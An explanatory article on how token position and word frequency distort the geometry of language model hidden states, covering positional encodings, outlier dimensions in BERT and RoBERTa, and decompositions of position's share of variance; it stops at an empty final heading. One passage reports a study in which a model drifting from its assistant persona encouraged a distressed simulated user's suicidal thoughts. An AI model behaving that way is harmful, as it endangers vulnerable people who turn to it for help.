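# How token position and word frequency distort the geometry of language model hidden states

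## Hidden states and the paths they trace through a text

A language model turns each piece of text it reads or writes into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list many times before predicting the next word. Researchers track how hidden states change through a text, hoping to learn what the model is working on, such as its topic, the stage of a calculation, or the character it is playing. But hidden states also vary with a word's position in the text and with how common the word is, and both can produce patterns that look like a change of subject or a new stage of reasoning.

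### Tokens, layers and normalisation

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) made most of their measurements on the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. This version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 24 layers, and 1,024 numbers in each vector. The model looks up a starting vector, or embedding, for each token and passes it through the layers in turn. A token's hidden state at layer 10 is the vector that layer 10 outputs for that token.

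Inside a layer, attention comes first and lets tokens exchange information. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. In models that write from left to right, a causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the old vector. Both add to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

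hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

This is the residual connection, and the running sum is the residual stream. Anything added to the sum early, including any trace of position, stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The model uses the sum after the last layer to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, some open-weight models of 2026 carry four such streams in parallel, so anyone studying those models has to specify which vector they mean by "the hidden state".

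Layer normalisation keeps the sizes of these vectors manageable. For a vector u it computes γ · (u − mean(u)) / sd(u) + β, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the vector's own coordinates and γ and β are constants that the model learns. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because normalisation removes their size and keeps only their pattern. Raschka (2025) explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that the original transformer normalised after each part of a layer, while GPT-2 and most later models normalise the input to each part. The order affects how distances should be interpreted. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that the residual stream is bounded in the older design ("post-norm") but not in the newer one ("pre-norm"). Song and Zhong (2023) found in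 *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that the average length of a hidden state in GPT-2 grows more than 100-fold across the layers. A distance that is large at layer 3 may therefore be trivial at layer 20.

### Two directions of change

Hidden states form a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. To study change along the columns, Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and followed the last token of each chunk through all 24 layers. They found that the paths cluster around a common route. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) also studies change from layer to layer, using averages over many tokens.

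A trajectory can also run along a row, from token to token at a fixed layer. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) follows the final layer's hidden states in this way while a model reasons through a problem. This is the kind of trajectory that position and word frequency distort, whichever layer is fixed. The literature also uses "trajectory" for a path through the layers, and Sarfati and colleagues even label the layer number as time, so readers need to check which direction a paper means.

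A token's position stays the same from layer to layer. Along a row, position increases by one with each token, so it rises together with anything else that builds up over the course of a text. Neighbouring points in a row also belong to different tokens, so the row doesn't trace the movement of any single thing. If "the" is followed by "lentil", part of the distance between their points may simply reflect that one word is common and the other rare.

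### How a model gets word order

Attention without a mask ignores token order. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them, so the model cannot distinguish "the cat sat on the mat" from "mat the on ..." (an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Most designs therefore supply position information explicitly.

GPT-2 and BERT use learned position embeddings. Each position has its own trained vector, which the model adds to the embedding of the token at that position. The hidden state therefore includes position before the first layer runs.

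The Llama, Qwen and Mistral families use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys and leaves the embedding unchanged. Each pair of coordinates rotates through an angle proportional to the token's position. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, derives that the dot product of a query and a key depends on position only through the difference between their angles. At 0.1 radians per token, the angles for tokens 50 and 53 differ by 0.3 radians, as do those for tokens 500 and 503.

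ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty of m · |i − j| from the attention score between tokens i and j, so the penalty grows with the distance between them. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own slope m. BLOOM and MPT use ALiBi (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026).

A model can also use no positional encoding, an option called NoPE. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards NoPE in layers that attend to the whole text, while other layers handle the local context. Raschka lists China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, among the models with this arrangement.

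Of these methods, only learned embeddings put position into the hidden state directly, but it can also get there indirectly. Encoders, which read a text in both directions at once, seem largely to avoid this. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) found that a small encoder with RoPE kept little trace of absolute position. In models that generate text from left to right, attention patterns carry traces of absolute position even with RoPE. As Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, RoPE by design gives such a model only relative distances, so it should treat the same word at positions 50 and 100 alike unless the surrounding tokens distinguish them. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated the same input 64 times and found that the hidden states of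 one token at different positions moved further apart with each layer. The causal mask contributes to this because it lets token 500 draw on five hundred tokens but token 5 on only five.

### Comparing and reading hidden states

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles.

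A high cosine between hidden states can mean very little because of anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the tokens are. For example, (0, 1) and (0, −1) are opposites with a cosine of −1, but adding (10, 0) to both gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. A single outlier dimension, a coordinate whose values are far larger in size than the others for nearly all tokens, can be enough to cause this. The vectors (50, 1, 2) and (50, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, but without their first coordinate the cosine is 0. Subtracting the average hidden state before comparing removes the shared part in both cases.

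Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a thousand dimensions to a few that can be plotted. It centres the points, finds the direction along which they spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9), the first component runs close to the diagonal and accounts for over 99% of the variance. The components reflect how much the points spread, whatever the cause, so if position moves hidden states more than topic does, the first component will mostly track position. A plot of the first two components can then make gradual change look like a series of turning points.

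A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates is enough to recover some property. Researchers fit the weights on hidden states with known labels, then test the probe on hidden states they didn't use for fitting. With only two coordinates x and y, a probe for past tense might be the rule "2x − y is greater than 1". A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains something that correlates with the label, but not that the model uses it. When two properties are correlated in the data, the probe's success also doesn't show which one the weights detect.

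### Generation as a path

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each new hidden state depends on everything before it. It is therefore natural to picture the hidden states as a moving point, and researchers hope that the point's path reveals things that are not obvious from the text.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, looked for stages of reasoning. They had versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems in numbered steps, took the hidden state just before each "Step" marker, and trained linear probes to tell the steps apart. The probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer. Hidden states from late in the solution also predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an ROC-AUC of up to 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*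 (2026) searched for phases in the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it worked through mathematics. The raw hidden states switched between clusters too often to give a coherent sequence of phases, but a learned compression of the same states gave stable phases.

Topic is easier to find. Song and Zhong averaged each text's hidden states over all its positions and subtracted the overall average. The resulting context means cluster clearly by document and subject.

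In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, ran PCA on the average hidden state for each role, and found a leading direction with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. They then tracked conversations turn by turn along a closely related direction. In one, with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Because the replies changed along with the hidden states, the evidence for "persona drift" in this case is stronger than a curve of hidden states alone would provide.

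Step 4 always comes at a later token than Step 3, and turn 10 at a later token than turn 9. When Sun and colleagues trained probes on shuffled step labels, accuracy fell to 0.59, but shuffling breaks the labels' link with both position and reasoning.

### Two texts, one movement

In a simplified example, hidden states have only two coordinates, and we record them at tokens 5 and 500 of two unrelated texts, a lentil soup recipe and a court ruling. Position contributes (−4, 0) at token 5 and (4, 0) at token 500 in any text. Content contributes (0, 1) and later (1, 2) in the recipe, and (0, −1) and later (−1, −2) in the ruling. The content contributions move in exactly opposite directions, but the full hidden states move by (9, 1) and (7, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Someone who saw only the hidden states could easily conclude that the two texts had developed in the same way.

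The numbers are invented, but real models have such a shared path. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) averaged the vectors at each position over 1,000 random sentences, which cancelled out differences in meaning and left a pattern in three main dimensions. Song and Zhong did the same at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position mean is the average hidden state at one position minus the overall average. It traces a smooth and often spiral curve from each position to the next, though how much of the hidden state it makes up varies a great deal between models. The curve persisted when they fed BLOOM random tokens, which have no topic or argument.

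In such cases, position is a confound, a variable that changes along with the one under study and can produce the same result. Token frequency is also a confound if, for example, a text opens in everyday words and moves on to technical terms. One remedy is to hold the confound fixed. Xiang (2026) studied how long hidden states keep a trace of the prompt in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Two prompts normally lead to different texts, so the hidden states would differ even if they kept no trace of the prompts. Xiang therefore put the same human-written continuation after both prompts and compared the hidden states along it. The words are then identical, and so are the positions if the prompts are equally long.

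Whether something is a confound depends on the research question, and the model may need it either way. Nearby tokens carry much of the information that predicts the next one, so a model needs a way to identify which tokens are near. Song and Zhong trace part of GPT-2's preference for nearby tokens to the position means. In more than 43% of its attention heads, the part of the score that comes from position peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions, and because the curve is smooth, neighbouring tokens also score highly. Subtracting position from a hidden state may show the topic more clearly, but it also removes information the model uses to direct its attention.

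## Position signals that pass through every layer of BERT and RoBERTa

BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version from 2019, are encoders with learned position embeddings. Both are trained to predict missing tokens from the words on either side, a task called masked language modelling. The base versions have 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) noticed that the most extreme of those numbers is nearly always in the same coordinate, and they tried to trace this to the position embeddings.

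In BERT-base, dimension 557 has the smallest value in 96.60% of hidden states. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 always has the largest value, and dimension 77 has the smallest in 88.19% of hidden states. If all dimensions behaved alike, each would have the smallest value about 0.13% of the time. Luo (2020), in *Catch the "Tails" of BERT*, the first version of the study, attributes RoBERTa's exceptions to the marker that opens every text, whose smallest value is usually in dimension 453. Which dimensions are outliers depends on the training run. When the team trained their own RoBERTa-base, the outliers appeared in other dimensions.

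Luo and colleagues concluded that the outliers are artefacts of position embeddings and layer normalisation. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links the same two RoBERTa dimensions to how common each token is.

### Constant and varying outliers

An outlier dimension can affect comparisons between hidden states in two quite different ways. Suppose it has the same value c in two hidden states, and the remaining coordinates form vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarity is s. The cosine of the full hidden states is then

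(c² + s) / (c² + 1)

With c = 3, unrelated content (s = 0) gives 0.90 and related content (s = 0.6) gives 0.96. Every similarity rises, but their order stays the same, and the increase doesn't favour tokens at the same position. A trajectory of such hidden states would appear to barely change direction. Centring the hidden states, as PCA does, removes the effect completely.

Now suppose the outlier is −3 early in a text and 3 late in it, with a single content coordinate of 1 or −1. Two early tokens with opposite content have a cosine of 0.8, while an early and a late token with the same content have a cosine of −0.8, so position determines which tokens look similar. If the value rose gradually from −3 to 3 over several hundred tokens, the trajectory would appear to drift. Yet the average cosine over all pairs is zero, so a measurement of anisotropy would not detect the effect.

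Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, also separate a coordinate's mean from its variance. Real outliers can have a large mean and also vary, possibly with something other than position. The finding that dimension 557 is nearly always the minimum doesn't show whether its value varies, or whether it varies with position. The same finding would result from a constant value of −10 or from values that run from −8 at the start of a text to −12 at the end.

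### From the position embedding to the last layer

Luo and colleagues propose that the outliers start in the embeddings. For each token, BERT adds together a vector for the token, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The first position always holds a marker called [CLS], which has no meaning as a word. The team suggest that training may have given this position a large negative number at dimension 557 to set it apart from the others. RoBERTa also opens its texts with a marker, but its outliers come from the embeddings of other positions, so the marker can't fully explain them.

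Layer normalisation then turns each coordinate into γ · x + β, where x is the standardised value. Each dimension has its own γ and β, shared by all positions. Extreme constants at dimension 557 can therefore give every token an extreme value there, even if only the first position had one before.

The residual connection carries the result into the first layer. BERT uses the older post-norm design, with two normalisations per layer, so each hidden state has been normalised 24 more times by the top of the network. On this account, the outlier survives because the residual connections pass it on and the learned constants keep restoring it.

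In this formula, β adds the same amount to every token, so it can only produce a constant outlier. γ can enlarge or shrink a difference between positions, but only if that difference remains in x. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that both β and γ contribute to BERT's outliers, in proportions that vary by layer.

Kovaleva and colleagues also ran a test that counts against the first part of the route. In uncased BERT-base, which ignores capital letters, the outliers are at dimensions 308 and 381. They set selected weights of the token, segment and position embeddings to zero, along with those of the normalisation that follows, and concluded that the distortion in later layers did not come from the input. So in the finished model, the later layers can produce the outliers without the position embeddings. Position embeddings might still have started the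 pattern during training, since zeroing weights afterwards can't undo what the later layers have learned.

BERT-large also fits the residual explanation poorly. In this 24-layer model, Luo and colleagues found an outlier at dimension 896 up to layer 10, then one at 678 up to layer 17. Dimension 122 has an outlier from about layer 16 to layer 19, and 928 has one from layer 19 to layer 23. The final layer has none. A residual connection adds vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it cannot move a value from dimension 896 to dimension 678, and something in the middle layers must create the new outlier. RoBERTa-large fits the explanation better, with one outlier that lasts from layer 1 to layer 23.

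### Decoding position with a probe

To test whether the outliers carry position, the team trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a token's position from its hidden state. For each possible position, the probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and it predicts the position with the highest sum. It adds no bias term, which would be a constant that doesn't depend on the hidden state. A dimension's contribution score is |w·v|, the absolute value of its weight w times its coordinate v.

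Position could be decoded almost perfectly from the lowest three layers, but much of this information disappeared in higher layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cites a similar finding that information about word order declines around layer 4 of BERT-base. Luo and colleagues took the outlier dimensions' high contribution scores as evidence that these dimensions hold position information.

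But a dimension can score high without varying. Suppose a dimension has the value −10 for every token, and the probe gives it a weight of 0.3 for position 1 and −0.2 for position 2. It then contributes −3 to every token's total for position 1 and 2 to every token's total for position 2. Its scores of 3 and 2 are high, although it can't help distinguish one token's position from another's. It acts as the missing bias term, which is useful if, say, some positions are more common than others in the training data. Multiplying w by the difference between v and its average would fix the problem, because a constant dimension would then score zero.

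The upper layers make the interpretation even harder. BERT-base keeps its outlier in nearly all hidden states, but a linear probe recovers less and less information about token position as depth increases. If the outlier encoded position precisely, the probe would have stayed accurate. The probe therefore shows a signal that varies with position and weakens in higher layers, but it doesn't show that the outlier dimensions carry that signal.

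The position information that remains in higher layers may also be spread unevenly across tokens. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found it mostly in sentence-ending tokens, such as the full stop and BERT's separator marker.

### Retraining without position embeddings

The most direct test was to train RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings, for up to 200,000 steps. The outliers appeared only in the model with position embeddings. However, the two models differed too much in performance for this to be strong evidence that position embeddings cause the outliers. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the token it has to guess, was 4.3 with position embeddings and 354.0 without them. That is the difference between choosing among about four equally likely tokens and choosing among several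 hundred.

This damage is expected because an encoder has no causal mask to recover position from. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a larger masked model and got a perplexity of 147.18 without position information, compared with 4.06 with learned position embeddings.

A model that has barely learned its task may lack outliers for that reason alone. When Kovaleva and colleagues pre-trained a medium-sized BERT, the normalisation constants at the outlier dimension began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss started to fall. If outliers come with successful training, removing anything essential would prevent them, even if it had nothing to do with position. The retraining test therefore can't establish what causes the outliers. It also doesn't show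 whether the outlier varies with position, since position embeddings could help produce a value that ends up constant.

A much fairer test would look for outliers in a model that has no position embeddings but still predicts well. Haviv and colleagues trained such a model. Their masked model with ALiBi, which changes attention scores and adds nothing to the embeddings, reached a perplexity of 4.00. They compared how well their models predicted but didn't look for outliers.

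XLNet provides a partial test of whether outlier dimensions depend on position embeddings, because this 2019 model builds relative distances into attention instead of adding position embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single dimension accounts for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity at its eleventh layer. In the final layer, the dominant dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A network can clearly develop an extreme outlier dimension without position embeddings, although XLNet differs from RoBERTa in other ways, so its outlier may have a different origin.

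In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later ruled out layer normalisation as the source of the special role of single coordinates. They provisionally attributed it to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights of most transformers during training. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it can treat individual coordinates differently.

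*From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured kurtosis, which reflects how extreme the largest values are (3 for a normal distribution), in GPT-2 models trained with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. The model with few outliers again had the worst perplexity, so this experiment has the same weakness as the RoBERTa test. Stronger evidence comes from a larger model. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Park and colleagues used a different optimiser from Adam to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and the usual outliers did not appear.

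### Setting the outliers to zero

Luo and colleagues measured how the outliers affect comparisons using a method they call clipping. They ran the models as normal, then set dimension 557 to zero in BERT's hidden states and dimensions 77 and 588 to zero in RoBERTa's.

Clipping the outliers sharply reduced anisotropy. Before clipping, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was above 0.5 in every RoBERTa layer after the first. Timkey and van Schijndel got a similar result by removing the five most dominant dimensions from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which left the average cosine at 0.25 or less in every layer. This result is about the constant part of the outliers.

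Self-similarity is the average cosine between hidden states of the same word in different sentences. With each layer's anisotropy subtracted, it rose after clipping. A constant outlier is enough to explain the rise. In the earlier example with c = 3, a pair with s = 0.6 has a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for unrelated words, a difference of 0.06. Removing the outlier increases the difference to 0.6, even though the words and their positions are unchanged.

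The word-sense test used 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the task was to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The team answered yes if the cosine similarity between the word's two hidden states exceeded a threshold. Always answering yes would be correct for half the pairs. Clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa, a gain of about 49 pairs for each model. The team chose the best layer and threshold using the same pairs they scored.

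Even this small gain may not involve position. Luo et al. tried only nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. If a constant outlier pushes most cosines into the range from 0.9 to 1, only the highest threshold is useful until clipping spreads the cosines out and makes several thresholds useful. In the first version of their paper, RoBERTa's best threshold was 0.9 before clipping and 0.6 after.

Comparisons of whole sentences are more informative because they were scored by rank, which needs no threshold. The team averaged each sentence's hidden states and checked whether the cosines ranked sentence pairs in the same order as human similarity ratings. On the STS-B dataset, removing the outliers raised the rank correlation (times 100) from 58.61 to 63.06 for BERT and from 56.60 to 60.61 for RoBERTa. It rose on the other six datasets too, sometimes only slightly. Removing a constant outlier would not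 change the order if the rest of each vector had the same length, so either the lengths differ or the outliers vary in ways that have little to do with meaning. The test doesn't show whether the outliers vary with position.

Clipping changed the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the sentence averages by at most half a percentage point on three sentiment tasks, presumably because a classifier can learn to give an unhelpful coordinate little weight. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so it can't reduce that coordinate's influence.

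RoBERTa still relies on its outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues switched off the two outlier dimensions in the normalisation at the end of every layer, the loss on masked tokens rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Switching off two random dimensions gave a loss of 2.00. Without the outlier dimensions, the model began to fill gaps with nonsense, such as "dinner" in a list of film genres.

A constant value could still be useful, because normalisation divides by the overall size of a vector. RMSNorm, a newer variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13), while (3, 4, 50) becomes about (0.10, 0.14, 1.72). *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers in this way to shrink the values in the other dimensions.

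The clearest evidence that outliers vary comes from Timkey and van Schijndel. At layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributes 88% of the average cosine similarity. When they removed it, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, so this dimension had largely determined which tokens looked similar. Luo and colleagues write that the outlier values show little variance, but both findings can be true. For example, a coordinate that ranges from 10 to 12 varies little relative to its size, but far more than coordinates that stay within 0.3 of zero.

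Part of that variation follows position. The dominant dimensions often take distinctive values for full stops and for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, the average cosine between two first tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. RoBERTa's inputs normally start with the same marker, which may explain much of this, but Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar gap in GPT-2, where the first token is usually an ordinary word. A dimension like this would produce a jump at the start of a trajectory, but not a gradual drift that places token 50 before token 500.

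## Measuring the share of a hidden state that depends on position

Probes and outlier dimensions can reveal a trace of position in hidden states, but they don't measure how much of a hidden state comes from position. Song and Zhong approached that question by splitting every hidden state into four parts:

h = overall mean + position mean + context mean + residual

They run C texts of T tokens each through a model and work at one layer at a time. If h(c, t) is the hidden state of token t in text c, the parts are:

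- overall mean: μ = the average of h(c, t) over all texts and positions
- position mean: pos(t) = the average of h(c, t) over the C texts, minus μ
- context mean: ctx(c) = the average of h(c, t) over the T positions, minus μ
- residual: resid(c, t) = h(c, t) − μ − pos(t) − ctx(c)

This has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, a standard way to separate the effects of two factors. A farmer who grows several kinds of wheat on several soils can average the yields over the soils to get an effect for each wheat, and over the wheats to get an effect for each soil. The remainder contains noise and any tendency of one wheat to do unusually well on one soil. Here the two factors are position and text, and the measured outcome is a vector instead of a yield.

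### The decomposition by hand

Suppose two texts have three tokens each, and each hidden state has two coordinates. The hidden states are (3, 1), (2, 1), (1, 1) in text A and (3, −1), (2, −1), (1, −1) in text B. Their overall mean is (2, 0). The two hidden states at position 1 average (3, 0), and subtracting the overall mean gives a position mean of (1, 0). The position means at positions 2 and 3 are (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting the overall mean from each text's average gives context means of (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B.

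For the first token of text A, the parts add up to the original hidden state, (2, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). The residual is zero for every token, so position accounts for all the change in hidden states within each text, and context accounts for all the difference between the texts.

Squared lengths give each part's share of the variance. After subtracting the overall mean, the squared lengths of the six hidden states add up to 10. The position means contribute 4 (1 + 0 + 1 for each of the two texts) and the context means contribute 6. Position therefore accounts for 40% of the variance.

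### A smooth curve in a few dimensions

Song and Zhong took their main measurements from 6,400 sampled sequences of 512 tokens. They ran the smallest GPT-2, BERT, a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters and Llama 2 7B on web pages, Wikipedia articles and, for some measurements, code from GitHub. They left out the first token of each sequence because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

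The position means occupy only a few dimensions. Their estimated rank, averaged over layers, was between about 9 and 13 in the four models, whose hidden states have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. It was about 8 in a small model that Song and Zhong trained on Shakespeare.

Position means are also nearly orthogonal to context means in GPT-2 and BERT, where the reported cosine between the two is 0.04 to 0.05. The cosine is about 0.15 in BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. Position and context therefore overlap more in Llama 2 than chance would predict, and removing one could remove some of the other.

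To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong computed the cosine between every pair of position means and expressed the resulting grid as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for more than 99% of the grid in GPT-2 and still 95.6% in BLOOM on random tokens.

The smoothness depends on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on sums written as "a+b=c", the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the grid, and the curve was visibly broken.

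Their first theorem connects smoothness to low rank. Let G be the T × T grid of cosines, and assume that the position means, scaled to length 1, add up to zero. The theorem approximates G using only k slow cosine waves, and bounds the error, after division by T, by

6 / (8k)ᵐ × D

where D is the largest m-th order difference between neighbouring entries of G (mirrored at its edges to avoid artificial jumps). D is small when the grid is smooth. With m = 2, ten waves give a factor of 6/6,400, or about 0.0009, and twenty waves cut it to a quarter of that. So a smooth set of position means must lie close to a low-dimensional space. The theorem doesn't explain why training makes them smooth, and its argument would apply to any smooth curve, in a language model or elsewhere. PCA also tends to draw gradual change as arcs, so the spiral shape on a plot is weaker evidence than the low rank.

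### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2's learned position embeddings form a smooth curve of this kind before the first layer. They are stored in a table with one row for each of 1,024 positions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the rows and found that three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance in the smallest model. In those dimensions, the positions form a helix.

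Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL. The first and last positions are outliers, and in OpenAI's models the first hundred or so positions stray from the helix. A reader of the post suggested that the helix could be useful because the same rotation, perhaps with a shift, could map any position to the one N tokens earlier.

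In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found that the helix persists in the hidden states of GPT-2 Large. It was still clearly visible after they averaged the states over 128 book passages and over the middle layers.

### What the relative norm measures

Song and Zhong measure the size of the position means with a "relative norm". Averaged over layers, GPT-2's relative norm is 0.84 on web pages and 0.76 on Wikipedia, though their layer-by-layer figures for Wikipedia average 0.86. BERT's values are similar, BLOOM's are about 0.3, and Llama 2's are 0.07 on Wikipedia, 0.14 on web pages and 0.21 on code.

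Song and Zhong compute the relative norm by dividing the operator norm of the position means by that of the hidden states after subtracting the overall mean. The operator norm of a set of vectors is the square root of the largest sum of squares that can be obtained by projecting them all onto one direction. A relative norm of 0.84 therefore does not mean that 84% of the hidden state is position.

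In the worked example, the position means have a sum of squares of 4 along their strongest direction, the first coordinate, so their operator norm is 2. The centred hidden states have a sum of squares of 4 along the first coordinate and 6 along the second, so their operator norm is √6, or about 2.45. The ratio of the two, the relative norm, is 0.82, although position accounts for only 40% of the variance. Squaring the ratio gives 0.67, which doesn't match position's share either. The ratio uses only the strongest direction of the position means and the strongest direction of the hidden states, and these may differ. If position produced a variance of 10 along one direction and content produced a variance of 1 along each of 90 others, the relative norm would be 1, but position's share would be 10%.

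Song and Zhong's figures do, however, set an upper limit on the share. They also report the stable rank of the position means, which is their total squared length divided by the sum along their strongest direction. It follows that

share of variance = (relative norm)² × (stable rank of position means) / (stable rank of hidden states)

In the example this gives 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.40, as it should. The stable rank of the hidden states can't be less than 1, so leaving it out of the formula gives an upper limit on position's share. The limits below follow from the results on web pages.

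| Model and layer | Relative norm | Stable rank of position means | Largest possible share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.98 | 1.9 | up to 100% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.48 | 2.2 | 52% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.075 | 1.5 | 1% |
| BLOOM, layer 6 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 12% |
| Llama 2, layer 6 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2% |

For Llama 2, the limit stays near or below 5% on all three corpora at every listed layer after the embeddings. In GPT-2, the relative norm stays above 0.97 up to layer 8 and then drops sharply, perhaps because the last layer only has to predict the next token. A trajectory through GPT-2's sixth layer could therefore contain a very different amount of positional information from one through its twelfth.

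A small share of the total variance can be misleading when a few extreme values make up most of that total. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds about 5% of the variance in the embeddings but 93% at layer 4. If position had no effect along that direction, it could explain at most 7% of the variance at layer 4, even if it explained all the variance in the other directions. Rescaling the coordinates can also change the share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that token identity accounted for 52% of the variance at one early layer of Gemma 2 with the raw coordinates, and 32% after they were all scaled to equal variance.

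Averaging hidden states over texts raises position's share of the variance. Suppose position accounts for 3% of the variance and the other 97% is unrelated from one text to the next. In an average over 100 texts, the unrelated part shrinks from 97 to about 1 while position's part stays at 3, so position makes up roughly three quarters of what remains. A plot of the average trajectory could therefore show mostly position, even in a model like Llama 2.

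### Models with rotary encoding

Measurements of this share in models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but several studies measure related quantities in slightly older models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Most of them find that position effects are strongest near the start of a text.

When Ning and colleagues averaged hidden states from the original LLaMA 7B, the first positions formed a long tail that ran into a dense cloud of later ones, with no helix. They caution that they can't tell from these plots whether RoPE causes the pattern, because the contributions from attention might become more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows.

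*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same decomposition to 32,000 text samples. After the first layer of Llama 3 8B, Yi 9B and Qwen1.5 7B, only the first few tokens had distinctive position means. In smaller models based on TinyLlama, however, positions throughout the text had distinctive means by layer 7.

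Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention scores depends on absolute position, after accounting for the distance between tokens. The average was 1.2% in Llama 3.2, on both natural text and random tokens, and most of the effect came from the first 25 tokens. Some individual heads had higher shares, up to 5% in Llama, 11% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Mistral 7B. These are shares of the variation in attention scores, so they can't be used as estimates for the hidden state.

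The variance between positions is also unusually concentrated in Mistral. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found that 5% of positions accounted for 68% of it, compared with 14% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 16% in Llama 3.1 8B. An average over all positions would be a poor guide to a typical token in Mistral.

Small position means can strongly affect a model's predictions. Dong and colleagues removed the position means of the first few tokens from the values that attention passes on. Llama 3's perplexity rose from 6.74 to more than 1,000, and Qwen1.5's from 7.97 to 217. Doing the same at positions 32 to 256 hardly changed either model's perplexity. Part of the increase for the first few tokens may come from leaving the overall mean in place, because removing that as well raised Llama 3's perplexity only to 17.20.

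### Subtracting the position mean

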